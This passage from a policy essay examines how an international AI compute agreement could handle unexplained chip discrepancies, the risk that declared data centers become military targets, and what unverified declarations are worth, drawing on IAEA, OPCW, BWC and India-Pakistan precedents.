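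Critics saw favoritism toward an American ally. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) compares South Korea's case with Iran's, which the Board considered in the same month. South Korea had used 3.5 kg of natural uranium in its undeclared enrichment experiments and Iran had used 8 kg, so the experiments alone hardly justified such different treatment. But Iran, unlike South Korea, had also been building a large enrichment plant.

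South Korea's late cooperation and the small quantities of nuclear material probably decided the case. Politics may also have influenced the outcome, since the IAEA's rules don't define how serious a reporting failure must be to count as non-compliance. The disclosure was less voluntary than it looked, because inspectors already had the plutonium samples and a new legal right to ask about the laser center.

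### Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared 27 production facilities, and the OPCW verified their destruction. Other countries destroyed the chemicals that Syria had declared and shipped abroad. The OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team in 2014 to examine gaps in Syria's declaration. Under Bashar al-Assad, Syria amended the declaration 20 times without satisfying the OPCW, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025).

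In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind three chemical attacks in March 2017, and to resolve the open questions. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the convention's members voted 87–15 to suspend some of its rights.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and OPCW teams began visiting suspected sites in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been involved in its chemical weapons program, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. Some of the rockets were the type used in Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). By then the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 problems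 it had identified with Syria's declaration since 2014.

In June the new government declared another production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August inspectors confirmed that the stocks they checked matched these new declarations, and they verified that 42 bombs had been destroyed, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. In October Syria said it had given the OPCW about 100,000 documents (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026).

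The OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, spoke of "important progress" on November 24, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026), but the case is still open. In May the OPCW said it could not consider Syria's declaration accurate and complete, and in September the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the remaining issues might involve large quantities of chemical agents and munitions.

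Russia has long accused the OPCW's staff of dragging out the case for political reasons, and did so again at the September meeting. The weapons found in May are strong evidence that the staff were right to keep asking. Their technical work identified the gaps, but only a new government began to close them.

The OPCW also gave cooperation more weight than completeness when it restored Syria's rights. The 2021 decision required Syria to complete every measure first. In November 2025 the members relaxed that condition so that the Executive Council could take progress into account, and in July 2026 the council restored the rights by consensus. This rewarded a government for correcting its predecessor's declaration. Applying the same precedent to a government that had made the false declaration itself would be risky.

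### Iran

In 2019 the IAEA asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and activities. Inspectors visited three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020 and found particles of processed uranium at each, according to the IAEA (2025). A fourth, Lavisan-Shian, had already undergone extensive "sanitization", the agency's term for clearing away evidence.

The Board called on Iran to cooperate in five resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024. In the last, it also asked for a full assessment, which the agency delivered on May 31, 2025. The agency concluded that Iran had failed to declare material and activities at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and that these places had been part of a secret program until the early 2000s. Iran had stored unknown nuclear material, contaminated equipment or both at Turquzabad until 2018 and then moved it to a place that nobody outside Iran knew.

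The assessment also included a case of material unaccounted for (MUF). The agency could not account for some of the uranium involved in Iran's undeclared experiments at a laboratory in 1995–2000, and did not know whether Iran had used it up, mixed it with declared material or kept it hidden.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), bases the finding on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time. It adds that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons, which is weaker than saying that Iran had diverted some.

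The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution, according to DW. Nineteen of the Board's 35 members voted for it, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, eleven abstained and two did not vote. Iran called the resolution political and announced a new enrichment site. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna had argued in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that there was no evidence of diversion to military purposes.

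The finding did not itself send the case to the Security Council. The Board left the timing of a report to the Council for later, and diplomats said the report would require a second resolution, as it had in 2005–06, according to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*. In June 2026, a year after the finding, the IAEA reported that Iran had still not engaged with the agency on the unresolved questions.

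The agency based its case on the uranium particles. The reporting failure was old, but it led to a finding of non-compliance because Iran refused to explain the particles. Politics influenced the timing and the size of the majority. Governments were also less willing to wait because Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which the resolution mentions, was growing, even though Iran had declared it.

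### Commissions, technical teams and votes

The cases involved different combinations of technical staff and voting governments. American and Russian arms treaties mostly used a confidential commission instead:

| Procedure | Who examines the evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral commission | Officials from the two countries | Both countries must agree |
| Technical assessment team, as in Syria | Specialists employed by the OPCW | The OPCW's member governments |
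| Governing board, as in Iran | IAEA inspectors | A majority of the governments voting |

Confidential commissions work well for resolving misunderstandings because neither side has to admit a mistake in public. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view. The two sides discussed this privately, and in 1977 the United States roughly halved the size of the shelters.

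Commissions work badly when one side is cheating. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking objects in space and did not admit the violation until 1989. A state can also call off meetings, as Russia did with the New START commission in November 2022.

Technical teams can keep a case open for years and preserve the evidence, as the OPCW's team did in Syria, but they can't force a government to answer. A board can put more political pressure on a state, but its members may vote with their allies, so the accused state can more easily dismiss a result decided by a narrow majority.

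An AI agreement could handle a discrepancy between declared and observed compute in three stages. A confidential commission would handle the first query. If the commission did not resolve it within a few days, the verification body's specialists would take over. Governments would vote only on cases referred to them.

### When both leading powers have a veto

That last step is the weak point of the draft by Scher and colleagues, because the draft's Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China. If the 800 missing chips were Chinese, China could block a finding against itself, and the United States could do the same if they were American.

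Adding members to the two-member council would help. The draft allows for expansion, and a council of nine, for example, could decide by a majority that included some states close to neither the United States nor China. Those two might not accept being outvoted on a matter this important to their security. Barring the accused state from voting would not help while the council has only two members, because its main rival would then decide alone.

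A more realistic remedy is to let the verification body's staff report the facts to all members without the council's approval. The staff could report that 800 chips were missing and that the state had refused access, and the council would decide only how to respond. Scher and colleagues also want the United States and China to run their own verification efforts, so each could compare the staff's report with its own intelligence.

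Negotiators could also let some decisions take effect unless members vote to block them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. Under a similar rule in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month, though Russia and China rejected the result.

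The precedents are limited because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection and Iran is much easier to punish than either leading AI power. Reversing the veto would help most with modest steps that the verification body could take itself, such as demanding a site visit or delaying a shipment.

### Punishing mistakes and tolerating delay

A verification body that treats every discrepancy as a violation will mostly accuse honest states. Suppose it examines 1,000 discrepancies and ten are deliberate. Even if its tests catch 90% of the deliberate ones and wrongly flag only 5% of the innocent ones, it will flag nine real violations and about 50 innocent discrepancies. States would learn to hide their errors, and operators would stop reporting missing chips that nobody else had noticed. South Korea might have disclosed less in 2004 if it had expected the IAEA Board to treat every old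 nuclear experiment as a violation.

Giving a state unlimited time to explain a discrepancy is also risky. In Iran's case, about six years passed between the first questions and a finding, and Syria kept undeclared weapons for more than twelve years. Delays like these would make a chip agreement almost useless, since a state with a few thousand hidden chips could finish a forbidden training run within weeks.

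The best compromise is to tolerate errors but enforce deadlines for explaining them. A state that explained a gap within, say, ten days and let inspectors check the explanation would face no penalty, even for an embarrassing mistake. Missing the deadline or refusing a visit would be a violation even if no chips had been diverted. The IAEA Board's 2025 finding against Iran rested on similar grounds, but it came years after inspectors first raised their questions.

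Until a gap was resolved, the verification body could withhold the same number of new chips from the state's deliveries. In the example, the state received 80,000 chips between counts. If the counts were 90 days apart, the 2,200 withheld chips would equal about two and a half days of deliveries. An honest state could tolerate that while it searched its storerooms. Withholding new chips would not stop a dishonest state from using chips it had already hidden, so inspectors would still need to visit quickly.

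## Whether declared locations become targets

An enemy could use a register of chip locations, compiled for inspectors, to choose missile targets. If the register included site plans and power connections, the enemy could identify the substation whose loss would shut down the most computers. Saboteurs and hackers could use the same details. Governments might therefore leave their most important sites off the register even if they intended to keep the agreement. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their draft.

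### Vulnerable data centers as a deterrent

The same vulnerability could discourage cheating. Scher and colleagues say that chips gathered in a few monitored facilities are easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Their enforcement measures go as far as disrupting a project to build superintelligence.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of Mutual Assured Destruction. A state that pulled far ahead in AI could dominate its rivals or lose control of a dangerous system, so its rivals would try to stop it before either happened. They could hack the training run or, as a last resort, bomb the data center or its power supply. A state that expects this has little reason to try to pull so far ahead. To keep the threat credible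 and avoid accidents, Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend building data centers far from cities, making the steps of escalation clear in advance and letting rivals see more of what happens inside the data centers.

The theory has serious problems, but if it is right, declarations make both sides safer, because each knows what it could disable and is less likely to panic over a rumor.

No event as visible as a missile launch marks the moment when a rival's AI becomes dangerous. The same cluster can run a chatbot one week and train a new model the next. A government relying on a list of chips could attack too early, or wait until the training run had finished.

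A strike might also fail to stop the project, because developers can copy a model's weights and code to another site. Destroying the chips would still delay the project, possibly for a long time if the country can't buy replacements.

During the Cold War, each side had weapons that would survive an attack, so neither could gain much by striking first. A country that strikes its rival's data centers first might keep its own AI while the rival loses much of its computing power, which could make a crisis more dangerous. The United States and China could both retaliate with nuclear weapons, which makes a strike on data centers less likely but also makes threats of one less credible.

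The theory also gives states a reason to hide, scatter or bury their chips. Vulnerable sites may deter a state that has already put most of its chips in them, but a state that fears attack will try to avoid putting them there.

### Attacks on data centers in 2026

Commercial data centers became military targets in 2026. In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone damaged a third, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that Amazon confirmed all three incidents. In September, the company concluded that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups or copies, which supports doubts that bombing a data center would end an AI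 project.

The evidence that Iran struck Amazon in Bahrain again on April 1 is weaker. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. The link to Amazon came from one person who spoke to the Financial Times (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it was attacking data centers that supported enemy military and intelligence operations (News On AIR, 2026, *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain*).

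In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers owned by Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. The sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use Nvidia A100 chips that Russia can't easily replace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. The drones' manufacturer said they had disabled several modules of a site near Kaluga with a design capacity of 63 MW, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026). A site that size would hold about 40,000 H100s if it used only those chips. The Ukrainian telecommunications company Datagroup said a Russian ballistic missile destroyed the equipment at one of its data centers on October 19, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

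### How much a list would add

The attackers found these sites without any treaty declaration. Amazon doesn't usually disclose how many data centers it has, but an expert quoted by Chan points out that such large buildings are hard to hide. The Council on Foreign Relations article links to Yandex's own blog for the location of the company's supercomputers. In April the Revolutionary Guard threatened OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi with a video that switched from a blurred satellite view to sharp night-vision footage. The caption read "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google", according to The Next Web (2026).

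A declaration would therefore reveal much more about some sites than others:

| Site | What outsiders can often find | What a full declaration would add |
|---|---|---|
| Large commercial campus | Location, owner, approximate power | Chips in each hall, power connections |
| Commercial site below 10 MW | Little, unless the owner advertises it | Location, owner and chips |
| Military or backup site | The building, but perhaps not its purpose | The fact that it holds AI chips |

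For a large campus, the coordinates are the least sensitive part of the entry, because anyone with a satellite image may already have them. The site plan and the power connections need more protection. If only three of a campus's ten halls contain AI chips, an attacker who knows just the coordinates has to hit all ten to be sure of hitting the chips, while one with a site plan showing where the chips are can aim at three.

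Small and secret sites pose a harder problem because they lose the most from being declared and are also the ones that other states most need to know about. A government might keep 500,000 chips at well-known sites and another 50,000 at hidden ones, so that it could keep working after an attack. Declaring the hidden sites would expose that reserve. But if the reserve consisted of H100s running at half their rated speed, it could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues in about 11 hours.

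### Iran's declared nuclear sites

The best-documented attacks on declared sites are those on Iran's nuclear program. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities to the IAEA by the time Israel began bombing. The Israeli attacks lasted from June 13 to June 24, 2025, and the United States attacked three facilities on June 22. According to the agency's June 2026 report, the attacks affected seven facilities that had held nuclear material and a reactor still under construction. Iran says the attacks also hit its newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the agency still cannot locate. The other 13 facilities were not damaged.

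The agency stopped inspections when the bombing started, and by the end of June it had decided to withdraw its inspectors. On July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections and reports, but Iran terminated that agreement on November 20. On February 2, 2026, Iran told the agency that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable." The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, and inspections stopped once more.

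By June 2026 Iran had still not reported on the condition of the damaged facilities or the nuclear material in them. It also sent no information on its undamaged facilities during the period the report covers, except for the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which it let inspectors visit in early June. The agency could no longer tell how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was. Before the attacks the stock included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which inspectors should normally check every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

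In November 2026 Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

### Did the declarations cause the attacks?

Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, has suggested that information Iran gave the IAEA helped its attackers. According to Iran International, he said the first site struck was a plant that made fuel plates for a research reactor, and that only the IAEA had information about its location. Outsiders can't test this claim, because attackers don't publish their intelligence. But the plant was at Isfahan, where Iran had eight other declared facilities, so foreign intelligence services had other reasons to study the area.

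The pattern of the attacks suggests that a site's purpose mattered more than whether Iran had declared it. The June 2025 attacks spared more than half of the declared facilities but damaged a plant at Khondab that the IAEA does not class as a nuclear facility. The plant makes heavy water, which some reactors use, and Iran reported another attack on it in March 2026. The Isfahan declaration probably did not cause the June attacks either, because three weeks before Iran made it, Axios' *Iran threatens to move nuclear material to secret sites* (2025) reported that Israel was preparing to strike.

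The declarations may still have done harm, since years of inspection reports could have helped the attackers choose their targets within the sites. Placing the facilities under international inspection also did not protect them from attack.

The evidence is stronger that attacks, and even threats of attack, damage reporting. In May 2025, while inspectors still had access to Iran's uranium, the country's foreign minister warned the UN and the IAEA in a letter that Iran might move the uranium from declared sites to secret ones, Axios reported. Attacks gave Iran a reason to withhold information about sites that inspectors had been able to visit, but they can't explain all of its secrecy. Iran had already stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021 and had hidden nuclear work long before that.

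A strike on a declared data center could have the same effect. Suppose a missile hits a site with 100,000 H100s and the state says that 40,000 burned. If the state had secretly moved those 40,000 chips instead, they could pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 14 hours. An agreement should therefore require states to list surviving chips soon after any attack and let inspectors from countries outside the conflict examine the wreckage. Nuclear safeguards already require a report "without delay" in such cases. Iran's failure to provide one suggests that the rule would work best for states that still wanted the agreement to survive.

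### India, Pakistan and START I

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, under an agreement signed in 1988 and in force since 1991. Each side must refrain from "undertaking, encouraging or participating in, directly or indirectly," any action aimed at destroying or damaging the other's installations, according to the text in the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024). Each side gives the latitude and longitude of its installations on January 1 and whenever there is a change. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* notes that neither has to describe in detail what it does there.

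India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations for the 35th consecutive time on January 1, 2026, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026). RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026) reported that the exchange went ahead although the two countries had fought for four days the previous May and relations were still frozen.

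The India-Pakistan exchange is good evidence that enemies can share locations for decades without the lists leading to attacks, but weaker evidence that the pledge not to attack is what prevents them. Both countries have nuclear weapons, which may also deter attacks. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) warns that strikes on nuclear sites could have grave humanitarian and environmental consequences. A strike on a data center would not spread radioactive material, so attackers would have one less reason to hold back. The agreement also has no inspections, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list.

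In START I, the United States and the Soviet Union went further and exchanged coordinates and site diagrams for their missile bases and other nuclear weapons facilities. They did so under a separate confidential agreement, and neither could publish the other's information without consent. This kept the details from the public and third countries, but each government still gave them to the one whose missiles were aimed at it. Both could accept this because satellites had already found the missile silos, and submarines hidden at sea could retaliate if the silos were destroyed. Rivals already know where large data centers are, as they did with the silos. But to have a hidden reserve comparable to the submarines, a state would have to conceal some of its chips, which the agreement would forbid.

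### Ways to reduce the risk

A confidential register would protect sites from terrorists and outside governments, but not from the United States or China if both received it. The verification body could therefore give member governments its findings but withhold site plans and details of power connections.

Secrets can still leak. According to Iran International, an Iranian official complained in 2021 about sensitive details in IAEA reports, which go to member states and often reach the media. When the agency circulated a confidential report on Iran on November 13, 2026, Reuters and the Associated Press published parts of it the same day. The IAEA shares its design files with far fewer people than it does these reports, but a spy or hacker would need to steal only one copy.

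States could instead declare coarse locations. Rounding coordinates to the nearest degree places a site within an area of about 9,500 square kilometers at the latitude of Beijing. That would probably hide a small site, such as a room with 100 chips, but analysts could still find a large one, such as a 100 MW campus. Inspectors would need the exact address before a visit, and a dishonest state could bring in borrowed chips before handing it over. States should therefore have to supply the address within hours of a request.

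Delayed disclosure would keep each entry sealed until inspectors chose that site, using the cryptographic method that Philippe and colleagues designed for North Korea. The protection would weaken over time, because a data center can't move once inspectors know where it is. If inspectors opened a random 5% of the entries every quarter, they would see about 64% of the sites within five years. Sealed entries would also make it harder for other states to notice a missing site, since they would have to ask about one location at a time.

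A pledge not to attack declared sites would give states a reason to declare them, because a data center left off the register would not be protected. The pledge would have to cover cyberattacks and attacks on power supplies, since either can disable a data center without touching the building. It would also need a rule for declared data centers that do military work. Otherwise an attacker could give the same justification as the Revolutionary Guard, and a government could use the pledge to shield a military command center.

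Vague pledges not to attack certain sites have a poor record. On October 11, 2026, President Trump announced an immediate "energy ceasefire" between Russia and Ukraine without giving details. Ukraine reported an attack on a power plant in Kharkiv that evening (Blann, Morton and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says Russia and Ukraine agree to an 'energy ceasefire'*). IAEA members declared in 1985 and 1990 that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, but Iran's facilities were still attacked. A pledge not to attack AI sites should at least define and list the protected sites, as India and Pakistan do for their nuclear facilities. Even then, it would not bind countries that had not joined.

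A pledge would also conflict with deterrence by sabotage. If it protected a state that was openly training a forbidden model, other governments would probably ignore it. If it lapsed whenever the verification body found a violation, the finding could become a pretext for war. Israel attacked Iran the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, although the Board had not authorized force. Negotiators should require a separate decision to lift the protection. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, however, the United States and China could each veto that decision, so the pledge would protect both even if they cheated.

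## What declarations are worth when they cannot be checked

States could exchange lists of their data centers years before they let inspectors in. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations since 1992 without any inspections. Other states cannot be sure that such a list is accurate, but it commits the state that signs it to a claim that later evidence could disprove.

Suppose a journalist photographs a 30 MW data center full of AI chips that no government has ever mentioned. A state that has never listed its data centers can say that it was never asked to. But if the state has signed a list of every site above 10 MW, the photograph shows that the list was false, as would evidence from a rival's satellite or an engineer who has emigrated.

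The discovery would not by itself prove that the government lied, since poor records made some first declarations under other treaties incomplete. A government could plausibly overlook a room with 20 chips, but it could hardly overlook a 30 MW building guarded by its own soldiers.

### When cheating pays

A government that is thinking of hiding a site can compare what it would gain with what it would risk. Cheating pays when:

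gain > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

The figures in this example are invented and have no unit:

| | Gain | Chance of exposure | Loss if exposed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a declaration | 10 | 20% | 40 | 8 |
| With a declaration | 10 | 30% | 50 | 15 |

Without a declaration, cheating pays, because 8 is less than 10. With one, it does not, because 15 is more than 10.

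Exposure here means that others find the site and can show that the state broke its word. Suppose there is a 40% chance that someone finds the site, with or without a declaration. A state that has declared nothing might explain the site away half the time, leaving a 20% chance of exposure, while one that has signed a false list might do so only a quarter of the time, leaving a 30% chance. Exposure also does more damage to the state that signed, because it has lied as well as broken the rules.

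In this example, the higher chance of exposure matters more than the larger loss. A 30% chance of losing 40 would deter the state, while a 20% chance of losing 50 would only make it indifferent.

The result also holds only if the gain is modest. A government that expected a decisive military lead from a forbidden training run might put the gain at 100, and at a 30% chance of exposure the loss would have to exceed 333 to deter it. Other governments must also be willing to impose the loss, and a government considering cheating must expect them to. If it believes its chance of exposure is only 15%, it will cheat even if the true figure is 30%. Finally, if deterrence fails, exposure does not undo the violation, and a run that takes a few days could be over long before anyone finds the site.

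### Compiling the list and keeping a lie consistent

Preparing a declaration is useful to a government even if no other country reads it, because the government has to gather the information first. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, draws on interviews with 53 experts on the Biological Weapons Convention. In those interviews, many national delegations said that preparing yearly reports helped them understand their own laboratories and biodefense programs. Preparing a first chip list would similarly show a government which companies it needed to ask.

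A false list also creates witnesses who could expose it. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden site has a 2% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. With five such people, the chance that at least one reveals it within five years is about 40%. With twenty, it is about 87%. The 2% is invented, and a state could push the real figure much lower by picking loyal staff and threatening their families. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

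A state that lies in one declaration has to keep later ones consistent with it. If it hides 20,000 chips in 2027, it must leave them out of every later report, along with the staff who run them and the electricity they use. If it wants to declare them in 2030, it needs a false account of where they came from. An honest state only has to update its records, so it can show restraint with little effort, though its declarations reveal secrets.

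### Yearly reports on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. Since 1987 its members have exchanged yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures. These now cover high-security laboratories, biodefense programs, unusual disease outbreaks, scientific publications, relevant laws, past weapons programs and vaccine plants. Negotiations on inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

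Fewer than half of the convention's members filed reports in any year before 2021, according to Shearer and colleagues. The number rose to a record 113 in 2024, about 60% of the membership. Daniel Feakes, who heads the convention's small support unit, told delegates in August 2025 that 35 members had never filed, down from 62 in 2020 (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025, meeting transcript). His unit had trained officials from 145 countries since 2022, which probably explains part of the improvement.

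The reports did not expose the largest known violation, a huge secret weapons program that the Soviet Union ran through the first years of reporting. Western intelligence agencies had suspected the program since an anthrax leak in 1979, but their governments took it up at the highest level only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its research directors, defected to Britain in 1989. When British and American officials visited four institutes in January 1991, staff told them that enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

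President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in April 1992 that the program had existed. Later that year a deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, admitted that banned activities had continued from 1946 until March 1992, according to *Russia broke germ weapons ban*, an Associated Press report in The Independent. Russia also described the program on a new form for reporting past weapons work. The United States and Britain found the account inadequate, and in September 1992 Russia agreed to clarify it. The written declaration gave the two countries something specific to question, but no way to compel an answer. Russia never let them into its military laboratories, and the talks had lapsed by 1996.

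The State Department's *2025 arms control treaty compliance report* calls Russia's filings since 1992 "incomplete and misleading" and asserts that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons program. The department says Russia has consistently reported "nothing new to declare" about its biodefense research and has never disclosed its Defense Ministry sites. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that Russia denies having biological weapons or an illegal program. The American assessment relies partly on secret intelligence, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

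Experts mostly judge the reports unfavorably. Shearer and colleagues conclude that the reports have not meaningfully increased confidence in compliance, although many of their interviewees still valued them. No one is responsible for checking the reports or following up on gaps. Feakes said the reports were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification." CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) also says that they contain too little detail for anyone to judge compliance.

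Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) are still arguing about how to improve their declarations. In February 2026 they could not agree on whether a new text should list past proposals, according to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026). They did agree that a conference in 2027 should set up a group on compliance and verification.

This record is a weak test of what unverified declarations can do, because the reports were never meant to show compliance and a state could file almost nothing without breaking a rule. The record is better evidence of what happens when declarations are vague and nobody is responsible for reading them.

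### Cheap talk and false reassurance

Game theorists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it. An honest government and a dishonest one can both publish a reassuring list, so others may learn very little from it. Suppose a fifth of governments are hiding chips. If every government files a list, the chance that a given government is hiding chips is still 20%. If all the honest governments file but half of the cheats refuse to sign a false list, the chance that a government that files is hiding chips falls to about 11%.

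A list is informative only if signing a false one is risky enough to deter some cheats. A specific list creates that risk, but only where evidence is likely to surface and the government cares about its reputation. A similar problem came up in August 2026, when some delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention worried that scientific advisers' declarations of conflicts of interest would be ineffective without sanctions. Richard Guthrie, who has filed such declarations himself, replied in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that an expert who filed a false one could lose future posts and funding. That is a good answer for scientists, whom a committee can replace, but a weak one for the United States or China, because other countries cannot simply stop dealing with them.

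A false list could also do harm if other states believed it. In the invented example, a declaration left the chance of finding the site at 40%. If rivals trusted the list and searched less, that chance might fall to 25%. The chance of exposure would then be about 19% and the expected loss 9.4, so the state would again gain by cheating.

Governments can guard against relying too much on unverified lists by labeling them as unverified and continuing to look for hidden sites. The search is harder for small countries without satellites or spies of their own. In any country, a reassuring list could become an argument for cutting the intelligence budget.

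False reassurance has probably not been a big problem with the biological reports, because few officials read them regularly. In a survey of about 60 national officials in late 2024, 29% said they never looked at other countries' reports, and only 7% read them regularly. Officials who don't read the reports also won't notice mistakes in them.

### Unequal burdens and missing penalties

Honest, open countries bear most of the burden. A third of the officials in the same survey spent more than two weeks preparing their country's report. Open countries are also easier to catch. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed American biodefense projects that, according to diplomats, the United States had left out of its yearly reports. A newspaper in a dictatorship could not have published such a story. In the inequality, a declaration might give an open state a 30% chance of exposure and a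 closed one only 10%. If exposure means a loss of 50, the closed state's expected loss is 5, so it would still cheat.

An open state could make its filings conditional on similar ones from its rivals. This limits one-sided disclosure, but the exchange can then break down, and a state that files nothing makes no claim that others can prove false. Under the Vienna Document, a political commitment among countries in Europe, North America and Central Asia, governments share data on their armed forces every year. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, several countries stopped meeting their commitments to Russia. In January 2024, Russia cited this as its reason for withholding its own data, which it had last provided in December 2021. The State Department says the missing data makes it harder to assess Russia's conduct.

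Demands for equal treatment can hurt open countries in another way. After the visits to Soviet institutes, Russia insisted on seeing Western sites, including two owned by the American drug company Pfizer. Pfizer agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Its anger, and later the wider drug industry's, helped lead the United States to reject inspections in 2001. A chip list would intrude on companies less than a visit, but negotiators should expect similar resistance if a rival used the list mainly to make accusations.

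A state caught cheating may also face no serious penalty. The State Department reports that the United States held no talks with Russia about biological weapons in 2024. The United States did impose sanctions on three Russian government bodies and four companies, but the department does not claim that the sanctions changed Russia's behavior. If other states impose only half the penalty assumed in the example, the loss falls from 50 to 25, the expected loss falls to 7.5, and the state gains more from cheating than it expects to lose.

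Exposing a violation sometimes leads a government to correct it. After years of American complaints about the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet foreign minister called it "a clear violation" of the missile defense treaty, and by 1991 the Soviet Union had begun to dismantle it, according to New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*. But the Soviet leadership wanted better relations with the West at the time, and a government without that motive might have kept the radar.

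Countries that export AI chips could make a penalty more likely by announcing in advance that they would suspend deliveries to any state that filed a false list. Like delaying deliveries over missed reports, this would work better against importers than against China. It would have almost no effect on the United States, which designs most of the world's AI chips.

### Declaring AI compute without an agreement

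A government does not need a treaty to publish a list of its AI data centers. Krawec suggests that AI developers might voluntarily publish more, such as summaries of their computing use, to avoid stricter laws. She also points out that states can use the IAEA's voluntary scheme to report more often than their agreements require. Governments could likewise choose to publish updates on their chips every quarter.

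How much such a statement is worth depends on what it would take to prove it false:

| Statement | Evidence that would prove it false |
|---|---|
| "We develop AI responsibly." | None that everyone would accept |
| "We have about 800,000 H100-equivalents." | A count of most of the country's chips |
| "This list contains all our AI sites above 10 MW." | One more site |

China's published total of its AI computing capacity is a statement of the second kind. The third is much easier to disprove, because a single discovery is enough. A government could word it like this:

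> The attached list includes every site on our territory, including military sites, that held AI chips and had a power capacity above 10 MW on January 1, 2027. It also includes every such site abroad that our government or companies controlled on that date. We will publish any correction within 30 days of discovering an error.

The date prevents the government from claiming, without evidence, that it built a newly found site outside the period in question. Including military sites stops it from relabeling a secret data center as an army building. The promise to correct errors makes it harder to pass off a known omission as an oversight. The government would also have to define "site", so that it could not divide a 30 MW campus into four sites of 7.5 MW.

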